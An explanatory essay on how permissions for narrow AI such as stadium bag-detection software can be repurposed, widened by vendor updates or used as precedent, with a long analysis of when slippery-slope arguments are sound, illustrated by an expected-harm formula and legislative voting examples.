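# Permitting narrow AI and the risk that it is repurposed or widened

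## What is the worry about permitting narrow AI?

Governments that are wary of AI in general often allow it for one limited task. Suppose a city lets a football stadium use security camera software that raises an alert when a bag has been unattended for several minutes. Hardly anyone objects, because the bag might hold a bomb, no guard can watch two hundred screens at once, and the alerts concern bags and include no names. France passed a law allowing this kind of video analysis for the period around the 2024 Paris Olympics.

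The worry about narrow permissions is that letting the stadium use software to detect unattended bags makes other uses more likely, even though the city never agreed to them. To decide whether a bag is unattended, the software may have to track who put it down, and the police could ask the operator to use it to follow people. After two uneventful seasons, the legislature could extend the permission to railway stations and allow the software to flag loitering. The supplier could then ship an update that replaces the bag detector with a model that searches the footage for whatever an operator types.

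### What counts as narrow, and what counts as permission

Narrow AI is AI built for one task or a small set of related tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives chess programs, search-engine ranking and classifiers of animal species as examples. General-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, can do many distinct tasks and be built into many products.

The line between narrow and general-purpose AI is less clear than the examples suggest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats self-driving cars as narrow, but counts a system as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks or be adapted to do them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists even AlphaFold 3, a specialised-sounding program for predicting the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose, because scientists can adapt such models. A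 model that learned to predict protein structure also helps to predict how proteins interact and where small molecules bind to them, and to design cyclic peptides (short ring-shaped chains of amino acids). An official who permits "a structure predictor" has therefore permitted more than the phrase conveys. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found few legal definitions that capture generality at all, so the law gives little help in drawing the line.

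Permitting AI by task comes partly from a time when the distinction between narrow and general AI hardly mattered. *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024), by the campaign group the Center for AI Policy, argued that regulating by use made sense as recently as five years earlier, when essentially all AI was narrow. Regulators could find the riskiest uses and hold them to a higher standard, because a system that sorted X-rays would not do anything else.

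A system is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a model that writes working code can also help people write malware. This property is separate from narrowness. General-purpose systems are dual-use almost by definition, but a narrow system can be too, as the bag detector is if it can also follow the person who carried the bag. Repurposing is the act of putting an existing system, its data or its method to a use other than the one permitted. Many dual-use systems are never repurposed, so the claim that a system will be repurposed needs evidence beyond the fact that it could be.

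"Permission" also covers several acts. A regulator may approve a product after reviewing it. A legislature may write an exemption into a general ban, or authorise a trial with an end date. Or the authorities may tolerate a system that nobody asked them about. Approvals and exemptions usually leave a text that states what the system is for, and critics can later compare a new use with it. If a system was only tolerated, there is no such text, so it is hard to say afterwards what the public had accepted.

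### Three routes to a dangerous use

The stadium case went wrong in three ways at once. The police repurposed the software, the legislature found a second permission easier to grant after the first (the precedent effect), and the supplier's improvements made the product more general. Each of these routes requires its own kind of evidence.

Repurposing is the easiest to document. The British internet provider BT installed a filter, Cleanfeed, to block child abuse images, and later used it to block Newzbin2, a site at the centre of a film-piracy case. Techdirt's *Classic Function Creep As EU Police May Gain Access To Asylum Seekers* says BT could block the site because the filter was already in place. Installation is often the expensive part of a new use, and BT had already done it for a much more sympathetic purpose.

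Cameras that read licence plates are a larger example. Flock, an American company, sells them to cities and police departments. According to a 2026 opinion article in Live Science, *Cameras have quietly appeared in thousands of US cities*, US Customs and Border Protection gained access to more than 80,000 of the company's cameras, authorities have used them to surveil protests, and officials in Texas used the data in 2025 for an abortion investigation. Flock responds that the cities control how they share the information.

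To show that a system has been repurposed, an investigator needs search logs, access agreements or court orders that tie it to a second purpose. The investigator also has to work out whether the second user would have managed without the system. A border agency, for example, could in principle put up 80,000 cameras of its own, but that would take money and time and would probably cause a public argument.

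The precedent effect doesn't depend on shared equipment. Even if the legislature scrapped the bag detector and bought a different system for the railway stations, the stadium precedent could still make the vote easier. *'You Wouldn't have Your Granny Using Them'*, a study of attitudes to civil drones, found a similar worry among members of the public, who feared that socially useful flights would come first and frivolous or intrusive ones later. One participant said, "to start off, it's quite tight, the rules, and then it becomes lax."

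Evidence for this route has to come from decisions and the reasons people gave for them, such as whether lawmakers cited the earlier permission and whether the same proposal failed in places that had never granted one. A series of ever-wider permissions is weak evidence by itself, because a terrorist attack or a fall in the price of cameras could have caused every step.

The EU created Eurodac, its fingerprint database of asylum seekers, in 2000 to work out which member state was responsible for an asylum application. A 2013 regulation let police forces and Europol request comparisons with the stored prints, and a 2024 regulation turned Eurodac into a database with "a multitude of purposes", in the words of Oxford Law Blogs (2025). These changes clearly repurposed the data. Whether they also show a precedent effect depends on whether the EU would have refused police access if someone had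 proposed it at the outset, which we cannot tell from the sequence of events.

On the remaining route, the system itself changes while the permission stays the same, without any misuse or legislative vote. Jay Stanley's *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (2025) describes how this happened in video analysis. Developers trained the older software on a fixed set of objects, showing it perhaps millions of pictures of horses and elephants, and it could detect little else. Newer vision-language models combine image recognition with general knowledge from text. Such a model might find a zebra in a video without having been trained on a picture of one, because it has the information that a zebra is like a horse with stripes. Users type requests in ordinary words, and Stanley's examples include a dog jumping on a couch and a Black man entering the neighbourhood. By early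 2025 the analysis cost roughly ten cents per hour of video.

*The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a European official who was delighted with the result: "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects." Flock's products have changed in the same way. Stanley's organisation, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reported that the company was turning its plate readers into video cameras and letting police search the data in plain language. Flock's own example, a search for a "landscaping trailer with a ladder", goes well beyond reading number plates.

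Someone has to test what the system can do after each update, then check whether the permission is for a task or only for a product. If it is for a product, the old approval may still apply after an update makes the system far more capable.

Either route can occur without the other. Engineers could restrict the stadium software to bags so thoroughly that nobody could repurpose it, and a legislature might still allow face recognition next because the software had succeeded. A legislature could also refuse every later request, and an update could still widen what the software does.

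### Function creep

Critics of surveillance have long called much of this function creep, the gradual spread of a system beyond its original purpose, usually without a new decision about the system as a whole. Hundreds of publications a year used the term, but Bert-Jaap Koops, who works on law and technology at Tilburg University, could find none that had analysed it when he wrote *The concept of function creep* (2021). Systems acquire new uses all the time, and people mostly call that innovation, so Koops started by asking why they sometimes use a pejorative term instead.

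Koops defines function creep as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. The stadium system's proper activity, meaning what it is supposed to do, is finding unattended bags. Adding fifty cameras or reducing false alarms would not change that activity, but following people would change it in kind, and people could reasonably contest that. If the city announces plans to track people and debates them in public, that is an ordinary political dispute, even if residents hate the outcome. It is function creep if the tracking arrives as a new menu option and everyone treats it as more of the same.

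Creep differs from innovation in that people fail to acknowledge the change. In the working-paper version of the article, Koops is concerned both that the new function may be troubling and that nobody has sufficiently recognised it as a transformation that needs discussion. Koops notes that the word "creep" suggests slowness, invisibility and stealth. The change looks linear, one small extension after another, but it is non-linear because at some point the system became a different kind of thing. No single step seemed large enough to require a vote, and the people affected never got to refuse the whole. On this view, they have lost something even if the system they end up with is a good one.

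Calling a change "function creep" therefore does not show that the new use is harmful. Koops treats the term as a move in an argument, used to expose the hidden jump and demand a debate about it, and that debate might end in approval of the new use.

Other writers explain what is wrong with function creep differently, and the differences affect which cases count. Privacy International's *The EURODAC debate* describes it as authorities breaking the promises they made when they collected people's information. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* describes it as officials redeploying data or tools without clear legal authority or safeguards. These accounts lead to different judgments about police access to Eurodac. A regulation authorised the access, which goes some way towards meeting the legal test. The European Parliament debated it, so it was hardly imperceptible, unless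 legislators passed it off as a technical adjustment. But even with open debate, the promise to asylum seekers was broken, because they had given their fingerprints under one set of rules and were then subject to another.

Some scholars doubt that function creep is an aberration. Prins (2011), in *Function creep*, calls it an inherent feature of innovation that still carries risks for privacy and data quality. Prins looks to citizens to keep it in check, provided governments are open enough to let them. Arif Kornweitz goes further in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, arguing that developers build algorithmic systems to be adaptable, so a system that controls workers' access to company grounds can easily be turned into one that tracks attendance or detects missing face masks. Kornweitz argues that calling this an exception wrongly implies that somebody had the system's functions under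 control, and ignores the question of who defined the "proper" purpose.

Kornweitz's main case is a partnership between the UN World Food Programme, which holds biometric data on aid recipients, and Palantir, a US data-analytics firm with ties to the intelligence sector. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the government would retaliate against them on suspicion of supplying data to American agencies, although the Programme said Palantir had no access to personal data. People were in danger even though no function had changed. Koops's definition misses this harm, though it seems closer to a harm of association than to function creep. The point about who defines the purpose is stronger, especially where officials merely tolerated a system, because there is then no agreed purpose to depart from, whereas a written approval at least sets a starting point.

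A system can also change in character without gaining any new function. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) describes systems that both support and control claimants, with the balance between the two shifting over time while the official purpose stays the same. A regulator who checks only for new functions would miss this shift.

### The cost of refusing

Refusing a narrow permission can also be a mistake. If the city refuses the bag detector because of what might come later, a guard may one day miss a bag that the software would have caught. The people who would have benefited lose out now, while the feared uses may never arrive. Albert Sanchez-Graells, in *Law, technology and broad socio-legal considerations*, makes the general point that precaution should be proportionate, since rules that are too strict could deprive society of advances that do no material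 damage to weightier values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related "evidence dilemma" for general-purpose AI, in which policymakers who act early risk adopting ineffective or even harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime. Narrow permissions raise a similar problem, because the clearest proof that a permission leads to bad uses comes only after it has done so, when the cameras are already installed.

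## When is a slippery-slope argument a good one?

A city deciding whether to permit the bag detector has to act on a prediction, because proof would come too late. Critics usually present that prediction as a slippery-slope argument. They say the city should refuse A, the limited permission now proposed, because granting it would make B, some worse use or permission, more likely. Suppose B is a law that lets the police use face recognition to follow people through every railway station in the country. Many people who would welcome the bag detector would hate such a law.

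Slippery-slope arguments take two forms. In the logical form, the critic argues that no principled line separates A from B. If the city may analyse footage to protect the public from bombs, it may also do so to protect them from wanted criminals, so anyone who accepts the bag detector must also accept face recognition. In the causal form, the critic predicts that permitting A will make B more likely, whether or not accepting A logically commits anyone to B. The legislators who vote on the railway stations in five years may understand the difference between detecting a bag and recognising a face, and still vote for B.

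A defender of A has to answer the two forms differently. LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, calls the first a consistency argument. The defender can answer it by finding a relevant difference between the cases, such as that a bag alert doesn't identify anyone. That difference doesn't answer the causal form, where the defender has to show that A is unlikely to lead to B. Lister (2006), in *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope*, agrees with the legal philosopher Wibren van der Burg that the "no relevant difference" claim isn't a slippery-slope argument at all. If the case for A also justifies B, and B is unacceptable, then something is wrong with the case for A, even if nobody ever proposes B.

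The legal scholar Andrew Koppelman, quoted on the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist, says slippery-slope arguments are empirical, and that people go wrong when they treat them as logical. That is true in most policy disputes, though logic can still help cause the slide from one decision, A, to another, B. Lister imagines two judges, Anna and Bob. Anna approves A on a principle that she thinks covers only A. Bob would have refused A and rejects the principle, but he thinks it also covers B. Because he has to respect Anna's ruling as precedent, he approves B, and the law ends up allowing both A and B, which neither judge thinks best.

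### Blurred borders

Some critics base the logical form of the slippery-slope argument on vagueness, as in the ancient Greek puzzle about a heap of sand. If removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then a single grain must be a heap too. A critic of the stadium could similarly argue that storing footage for 25 hours is hardly different from storing it for 24, that 26 is hardly different from 25, and so on until the city keeps everything forever.

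This is a bad argument. Lister explains that any exact cut-off on a gradual scale is a little arbitrary, but some cut-offs are still much better than others, and a day of storage is different from a century. Lister takes the example of the smallest acceptable jury from the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer. Nobody can give a deep reason for requiring six jurors rather than five. But once a court has settled on six, everyone can see where the line is, and if they all accept that there has to be a line somewhere, there is no reason to expect it to move.

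Vagueness can still produce a causal slope when officials decide one case at a time, as *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2003) shows. Suppose every possible case has a score from 1, the clearest case for permission, down to 0, the clearest case against, and officials treat two cases as alike if their scores are less than 0.1 apart. The officials permit a case at 0.95. The next applicant is at 0.90, which is close enough for them to follow the precedent, and the one after that is at 0.85. By steps of this size they eventually permit a case at 0.10, which they would have rejected if it had come first. Officials could catch the error by looking back over the whole series, but comparing each application with the previous one takes less effort.

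The same process can also work in reverse. Officials who begin by refusing a hopeless application may go on, by equally small steps, to refuse excellent ones.

A fixed line stops the slide only as long as people leave it alone. Rizzo and Whitman's example is the American voting age. Eighteen has no special merit, and the age would probably drift if officials judged each young person's fitness to vote individually, but the Constitution fixes it. Ordinary rules are easier to change, because an applicant who can't get an exception can campaign for a new rule. So it isn't enough to show that a line between bags and faces is possible. In *Slippery Slope June*, a 2022 series of posts on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh says to ask whether other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw the line there.

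### Why textbooks call it a fallacy

*The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* (Walton, 2015) traces the argument's bad reputation through a century of logic books. Alfred Sidgwick described it in 1910 as the "thin edge of the wedge" objection. Monroe Beardsley listed it among the informal fallacies in his 1966 textbook, but conceded in the 1975 edition that some slippery slopes are good arguments. When Walton searched Google's book database for the phrase "slippery slope fallacy", he found no results for 1960 and a peak in the 1990s.

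A current textbook chapter, Jarrette and Daly's *Slippery Slope Arguments*, defines the argument as the assertion that one step will unavoidably lead to a series of bad outcomes, made without clear evidence of how they would follow. Any argument that fits this definition is a bad one, because nobody should believe in an inevitable chain of events without evidence. But a critic can make a slippery-slope argument that provides evidence and doesn't claim inevitability. Rizzo and Whitman require only that the first step make the bad outcome more likely, even if it remains quite unlikely. If a critic could show that most cities with bag detectors had given the police wider access within three years, and that similar cities without them had not, the argument would not be fallacious, even if the critic later turned out to be wrong about this city.

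In *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates*, Mayo finds it remarkable that logicians were so quick to list slippery-slope arguments as a fallacy, because good examples are common. For example, a recovering alcoholic turns down a single drink, and most people don't try heroin even once. Logicians noticed that people often exaggerate the risk, but that is a reason to check each argument's premise about risk rather than reject all such arguments.

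### What the arguer concedes

Much of the later literature builds on Schauer's article *Slippery Slopes* (1985), which called A the "instant case" and B the "danger case". In Mayo's account of the analysis, the arguer concedes that the instant case is unobjectionable in itself. The danger case must be bad in itself, it must be describable in different words from the instant case, and allowing the instant case must make it more likely.

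Several objections sound like slippery-slope arguments but don't fit this description. A resident who thinks nobody should film football fans at all is objecting to A directly, whether or not it leads to B. Another resident might object that a permit for software that detects "suspicious situations" already covers loitering. Schauer calls this an argument from excess breadth, and the city can deal with it by rewording the permit.

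Schauer also distinguished slippery-slope arguments from objections to who is deciding. Someone might be happy with six-person juries and still deny that a court should have the power to set jury size. Mayo is rightly sceptical of this distinction, since people mostly object to such a power because of what the court might do with it next. Mayo also requires intermediate cases between A and B, because otherwise the arguer is describing a cliff. On that definition, a single update that turned the bag detector into a general search tool would be a cliff rather than a slope, but the city has little reason to care about the difference, since the harm is the same.

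Critics who concede that A is acceptable also tend to overlook the downside of refusing it. LaFollette complains that people who use slippery-slope arguments often show the same disdain for A as for things they think wrong in themselves. If they meant the concession, they would at least regret having to give A up.

### Slopes as chains of arguments

Rizzo and Whitman argue that a good decision can lead to a bad one because officials have to justify what they do. On their account, a slope in law or policy is mainly a series of arguments, in which accepting one makes the next easier to accept. One of their examples is publicly funded health care. Taxpayers who pay for other people's treatment gain a reason to care what those people eat. A proposal to restrict fatty food, which would once have looked like meddling, can now be defended as a way to save public money. Voters can still reject it,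 but they would give up any savings by doing so.

A critic who predicts a slippery slope is making a claim about future arguments, and so needs to know which reasons will persuade future decision-makers. For example, once a stadium has cameras and servers, the police can argue that adding face recognition would be cheap. That argument will persuade legislators who care mostly about budgets, but not those who opposed face recognition for reasons other than cost.

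Rizzo and Whitman also describe how exceptions multiply when judges feel sorry for certain claimants but want a reputation for following precedent. At first only the most soft-hearted judge makes an exception. A slightly less soft-hearted judge can then cite that ruling and make another exception with less damage to their reputation. In the end the rule is weaker than almost any of the judges wanted. A regulator who lets the stadium software search for one missing child could start a similar series of exceptions.

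Rizzo and Whitman answer two objections to slippery-slope arguments. The first is that if B is bad, we can refuse it when the time comes. They reply that "we" is misleading, because the officials who grant A often won't be the ones who decide on B. The second is that if A really leads to B, A should already look bad, so no special argument is needed. They reply that decision-makers often fail to see that far ahead, and the critic's job is to point out the consequence they have missed.

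### The test

The arguer has conceded that A does some good, and claims only that A raises the chance of B. These have to be weighed against each other, as another post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2022) suggests when it recommends asking whether B would be harmful enough and likely enough to count against A. Written as a formula, the test is:

**Refuse A if: benefit of A < harm of B × (chance of B if A is granted − chance of B if A is refused)**

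Suppose the bag detector is worth 10 units, B would do 200 units of harm, and B has a 5% chance of happening if the city refuses A. If granting A raises that chance to 8%, the added expected harm is 200 × 0.03 = 6 units. That is less than the detector's benefit, so the city should allow it. If granting A raises the chance to 12%, the added expected harm is 200 × 0.07 = 14 units, and the city should refuse. The added harm equals the benefit when the chance rises by 5 percentage points.

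The city should count only the probability that the detector adds to B, not B's total probability. Someone who multiplied the harm by the whole 8% would get 16 units and refuse a detector worth having, even though 5 of those 8 points would exist whatever the city did. Suppose instead that national politics makes B 60% likely anyway and the detector raises this to 62%. People would be right to be alarmed about B, but the detector adds only 4 units of expected harm, so the city should install it and fight B elsewhere. A detector that raised B from 1% to 9% would be much worse, adding 16 units, although B would still be improbable.

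The city can also use the test to value a safeguard. If a condition on the permit cut the rise from 7 points to 3 and reduced the benefit by only 1 unit, the city would do better to grant A with the condition than to refuse A. Volokh uses the term "slippery slope inefficiency" for the loss of a good A through fear of B.

### Problems with the test

The rise is hard to estimate because it is the difference between two futures, only one of which will happen. Mayo gives the example of a parent who tells a child that skipping piano practice today will make it easier to skip tomorrow. To judge the warning, the parent has to guess what will happen if the child skips and what will happen if the child practises. The child's two guesses are different, and at most one of the four scenarios will happen. Predicting surveillance law ten years ahead is harder still. In the stadium example, an official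 who knows only that the rise is between 3 and 7 points can't tell whether to grant A.

History can provide some evidence for a slippery-slope argument. Lister, drawing on Volokh, describes how the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraception for married couples in 1965, relied on that ruling in 1972 to protect unmarried couples, and later cited it when striking down laws against gay sex. The citations are stronger evidence than the order of the rulings that one led to the next, but judges also cite precedents for rulings they would have made anyway. The historical record is also incomplete. Rizzo and Whitman point out that a slippery-slope argument that persuades people may prevent the slide it predicts, in which case nobody finds out whether it was right.

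LaFollette concludes that people should mostly stop using slippery-slope arguments. He reasons that a critic who has evidence that A leads to B can present it as an ordinary prediction, and that one who has none is playing on fear. He adds that the arguments mainly persuade listeners who already disliked A. He is right that the critic needs evidence. But even if the argument is called an ordinary prediction, somebody still has to collect evidence about how future officials will respond to precedents and pressures, and weigh it against the benefit of A.

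People can also dispute whether B is harmful. Mayo recalls that opponents of votes for women warned that women would go on to smoke, work outside the home and enter politics. LaFollette quotes a preacher who argued in 1846 against freeing slaves because black men might then become governors and judges. These people predicted B fairly well but were badly wrong to think it harmful. Mayo, who supports gun control, even hopes the gun lobby is right that banning imported assault weapons would lead to more restrictions. For someone with that view, the increased chance of B is a reason to grant A.

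A very large harm can dominate the calculation even if it is very unlikely. If the benefit stays at 10 but the harm of B rises from 200 to 10 million, then allowing A need only raise the probability of B by more than one in a million to justify refusing A. Nobody can estimate a political risk that precisely. Van der Burg calls this the "apocalyptic" slippery slope, and LaFollette notes that people have used it against nuclear power, cloning and recombinant DNA research. LaFollette shows that the size of a harm is not enough by itself by imagining someone who warns that educating the poor will lead to a nuclear meltdown. The harm is enormous, but the warning is laughable because there is no reason to think that education would cause a meltdown.

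Requiring a plausible route from A to B rules out the silly cases. It doesn't help when the route is plausible but extremely unlikely. The formula then gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on a number nobody knows. In practice, people often accept such risks. Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) observes that we accept police departments even though they make a police state easier to create.

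Refusing A can also start a slope. LaFollette points out that omissions form habits, as actions do. In his example, parents who never go out to dinner, for fear of neglecting their children, may end up neglecting each other. Suppose the city refuses the bag detector and a bomb in a bag kills people at a match. In the backlash, the legislature might approve face recognition within weeks. Or the supplier might move to a country with looser rules, build a full tracking system there and sell it back to the railways.

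Both possibilities raise the chance of B if A is refused, which is the number the formula subtracts. If refusal would raise that chance from 5% to 9%, granting A would raise it only 3 points further, to the earlier 12%, and the city should allow the detector. If refusal would raise it to 15%, granting A makes B less likely, and fear of B becomes a reason to grant A. A supplier who warns that development will move abroad is therefore also making a slippery-slope argument, and should give the city the same kind of evidence as the critic.

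## How can one permission make the next one easier?

A critic who claims that the bag detector makes face recognition in railway stations more likely has to explain how the first decision would affect the second. Eugene Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* describes several ways this can happen, some of which don't require anyone to change their mind. Not all of them will apply in a given case. For example, Volokh lists six routes from gun registration to gun confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible. In both, a gun register makes confiscation easier to carry out.

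### Equipment that is already there

Without a register of gun owners, a government that wants to confiscate guns has to search every home, rely on informers or accept that many owners will keep their guns. With a register, the police know which homes to visit. The US Constitution also forbids searching every house in a town, but a magistrate might accept an entry in the register as enough reason to search that owner's home. Confiscation eventually followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, though Volokh says nobody can be sure that registration helped to cause it.

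Volokh's other example of falling costs already involves AI. A city puts video cameras on street lamps, reuses the tapes every day and doesn't connect the cameras to face-recognition software. Some residents like this arrangement but would oppose face recognition or a permanent archive. Once the city has paid to install thousands of cameras and protect them from vandals, adding both is cheap. In Volokh's invented figures, 60% of the public like the wider system in principle, but three in ten of them think cameras cost too much, so only 42% would vote to build it from nothing. The limited system gets 56%, because some people who want only limited use join that 42%. A few years later, the wider system passes with 60% because the cameras are already in place and cost is no longer an objection.

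Experience with one permission can also reduce doubts about whether a wider one would work. Voters often oppose a new programme because they expect the government to bungle it, and a modest version that works makes a larger one look safer. Suppose a tax office spends three years getting a fraud-detection model to work on a single allowance. Extending the model to every taxpayer would then seem much less risky, including to people who had supported the trial because it was small.

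In the street-lamp example, most of the public wanted the wider system all along, and only the price prevented it. Someone could reasonably say that democracy worked, though slowly. But the slide can also happen when few people want B.

### A vote among 100 legislators

Suppose a legislature of 100 members can allow no AI video analysis, limited use or wide use. Thirty members want wide use but would take limited use over nothing. Twenty-five want limited use and consider wide use the worst of the three options. Another 25 would rather buy nothing, but think that equipment should be fully used once the public has paid for it. The remaining 20 oppose any use, and would prefer limited use to wide use.

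| Members | Order of preference | B or nothing? | A or nothing? | B or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | B, A, nothing | B | A | B |
| 25 | A, nothing, B | Nothing | A | A |
| 25 | Nothing, B, A | Nothing | Nothing | B |
| 20 | Nothing, A, B | Nothing | Nothing | A |
| **Result** | | **B loses 30–70** | **A wins 55–45** | **B wins 55–45** |

If someone proposes B first, it fails badly. A passes because the 25 moderates vote with the 30 enthusiasts. After the state buys the cameras, someone proposes B again. The 25 members who had wanted to buy nothing now vote for it because they think half-used cameras are a waste of money. B passes, and the moderates, without whom A would have failed, get the result they like least.

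Nobody in this example changes their mind about surveillance. The slide happens because 25 members prefer either extreme to the compromise, a pattern Volokh calls a "multi-peaked" preference. If they had ranked A above B, as the 20 opponents do, B would have lost to A by 30 votes to 70, and the moderates would have had nothing to fear.

Before anyone buys a camera, a majority of the legislature prefers A to no system, B to A, and no system to B. Once the cameras are bought, the legislature doesn't go from B back to no system, because the members who disliked the expense can't get the money back by voting for repeal. A motion to scrap the system now fails by 45 votes to 55. A camera system that a city rents by the month should be easier to abandon than one it owns, because ending the rental would save money.

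The result also depends on how many of the 25 reluctant buyers switch to supporting B. B needs 51 votes, so at least 21 of them must switch. If five would rather waste the cameras than have widespread surveillance, the vote is tied and B fails. A critic who predicts this kind of slide should therefore be able to estimate how many current opponents of B would support it once the equipment was in place.

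### Enforcement and fine lines

People can also prefer both extremes to the middle because they hate to see a law flouted. Volokh imagines a country where marijuana is legal and any change in the law needs 55% support. A strictly enforced ban would get only 50%, but a lightly enforced ban gets 60% and becomes law. People then ignore it. A fifth of the voters had thought the ban slightly unwise, but they think open contempt for the law is worse, so they now support strict enforcement, which also passes with 60%.

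The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* gives the example of William Howard Taft, the former US president who became chief justice. Taft opposed national Prohibition because he thought it would be difficult or impossible to enforce, but once it was law, he upheld harsh enforcement, including wiretaps without a warrant. The post suggests several reasons why people might react this way. For example, a ban drives out the most law-abiding dealers, which makes the typical dealer less sympathetic, and politicians would rather look persistent than admit that a law was a mistake.

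In a hypothetical AI version, a city bans old diesel cars from its centre and allows software only to read number plates at the boundary. Drivers start covering their plates. Councillors who thought the ban was silly are annoyed that drivers are evading it, and they vote to let the software identify drivers by their faces. The feared step, face recognition, looks like a way to enforce the existing ban, so the council may never debate it as a new kind of surveillance.

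A limited permission can also lose its limits because officials get tired of applying them. Volokh's example is the obscenity exception to American free-speech protection. The Supreme Court once came within one vote of abolishing it, partly because judges found the test for obscenity so hard to administer. The Court had already extended free-speech protection from political argument to entertainment in the 1940s, partly because judges would otherwise have had to decide which stories had a political point.

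Suppose an immigration agency may use a language model to summarise asylum interviews, but not to judge whether applicants are telling the truth. One summary mentions that an applicant gave two different dates for the same event. Officials could call that summarising or the beginning of a credibility assessment, and the same question would arise in thousands of files. After a year of complaints and appeals, the agency might ask the legislature to drop the distinction. The legislature could do that by banning the summaries or by allowing the assessments, but a ban would be harder to choose if staff had come to rely on the summaries.

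Complaints of unfairness can also lead to a permission being widened. In another of Volokh's examples, a state offers parents vouchers for secular private schools only. Some voters who wanted no vouchers at all think it is even worse to discriminate against religious schools, so they help extend the vouchers to those schools. If only football stadiums could use crowd software, the owners of concert halls would probably complain of unfairness too.

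### When the law changes opinions

One permission can also make the next easier by changing what people think is acceptable. In 1979 the US Supreme Court let the police record, without a warrant, the numbers dialled from a telephone. When Congress considered similar tracking of email addresses and web pages in 2001, Volokh noticed that hardly anyone asked whether the telephone decision had been right. Both sides argued about whether the internet was similar enough to the telephone.

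Volokh thinks this can be reasonable. Congress banned peyote, presumably after listening to experts, so someone who knows nothing about the drug may infer that it is dangerous. If the law allows a kind of surveillance, people may likewise infer that it is acceptable. Volokh conjectures that the effect is strongest where people have no firm opinion, trust the institution that made the decision and find the subject too complicated to judge for themselves. If so, the effect is likely with AI, since few voters can assess a video-analysis model.

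The public may also forget the reasons that kept the first decision narrow. The Court's 1979 decision relied partly on the argument that telephone users knew the company kept records, because their monthly bills listed long-distance calls. This argument doesn't apply to web browsing, and it was no longer part of the debate by 2001. Similarly, a legislature might approve the bag detector because its alerts contain no names, and ten years later people might remember only that the law lets software watch crowds.

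In an unusually clear example, Vermont's highest court relied heavily on earlier laws when it ruled that the state had to give same-sex couples most or all of the rights of married couples. The legislature had allowed gay couples to adopt, banned discrimination against gay people and increased the penalties for hate crimes, so the judges no longer accepted that the state had a consistent policy of favouring opposite-sex couples. Some people had dismissed the idea that a hate-crime law would lead to gay marriage as "arrant nonsense". Volokh admits that the court might have reached the same result without those laws, and many people would say that the result was good.

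A permission can also make the next step look more moderate. In one experiment that Volokh describes, people compared a cheap camera with a mid-range one, and half thought the mid-range camera was the better deal. When the experimenters added an expensive model, people favoured the mid-range camera over the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Similarly, face recognition in stations is the extreme proposal in a city with no video analysis, but once the city has the bag detector, it might be the middle option between detecting only bags and using face recognition on every street.

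People may also learn the wrong lesson from the first step. Suppose thefts at the stadium fall in the season the software arrives, mainly because the club has also hired more stewards. If the public credits the software, support for extending it will grow for a bad reason. Volokh suggests that opponents of B should insist on a sound evaluation while A is still under debate, when they have some bargaining power.

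### Changes too small to fight

People may let a permission widen without being persuaded that it should, if each step seems too small to argue about. Volokh asks readers to imagine a ban on .50-calibre rifles, which are so rare that most people have never met an owner. Nobody expects the ban to do much, and most people don't care about it because they have limited time for politics and would rather spend it on large proposals. Journalists also prefer to cover something new rather than the sixth or seventh step in a series. Anyone who fights over a rare rifle looks like a fanatic, so a small group that cares a great deal can win repeatedly.

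This is close to what Koops calls function creep. For example, one software release might extend the stadium system to detect unattended pushchairs as well as bags. The next might detect people lying on the ground, which helps the medical team. Later releases might flag people who have stood still for ten minutes, first in case they are ill and then in case they are planning something. Each change is small enough to fit on one line of the release notes, and a club official would find it hard to object because they could seem to oppose helping someone who had collapsed.

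Anyone who compared the latest release with the original permit would notice the difference at once. This mechanism therefore works only if nobody makes that comparison, whereas the cost mechanism can work even when everyone sees what is happening.

### Lobbies and winners

A permission can also change who has political power. Volokh expects that if Congress legalised marijuana but banned advertisements for it, a large industry would operate openly and lobby against the ban. The industry would have money, employees and customers, which it could hardly have had while marijuana was illegal.

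Money isn't essential, because a law can change the size of a voting group. Volokh imagines a public in which half the voters own guns. Some 80% of owners and 25% of non-owners oppose a total ban on handguns, so 52.5% of all voters oppose it. The legislature then requires expensive safety training for new buyers. Fewer people take up guns, and over the years owners fall to 40% of voters. Opposition to the ban is now 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 25% = 47%, so the ban could pass even though opinion within each group hasn't changed.

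Suppose a country allows driverless lorries on a single motorway. The operators soon have depots, investors and a trade association, all of which would benefit from access to ordinary roads. Meanwhile some lorry drivers retire or find other work, leaving fewer voters with a personal reason to object. Support for wider use could then grow in the same way as support for the handgun ban did.

A victory can make the winners look stronger even if it changes nobody's real power. In 1991 the US House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure opposed by the National Rifle Association. Charles Schumer, then a congressman, said the association had lost its "aura of invincibility", and one newspaper hoped the momentum would bring higher fees and closer monitoring of dealers. Volokh explains momentum as a guess legislators make when they have poor information. They can't measure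 how many votes a lobby controls, so they look at whether it has been winning. If a civil-liberties group had blocked every surveillance bill for a decade and then lost the vote on the bag detector, some legislators would probably be less afraid to oppose the group next time.

### Good policies lost through fear

Suppose the 25 moderates among the 100 legislators can foresee that A would lead to B. If they vote against A, it fails by 30 votes to 70 and the state buys nothing. They prefer that to B, so their vote is sensible. But 55 of the 100 members would rather have A than nothing, and they don't get it. Volokh calls this "slippery slope inefficiency." If A was a good policy, the people it would have protected go without that protection because the moderates feared B.

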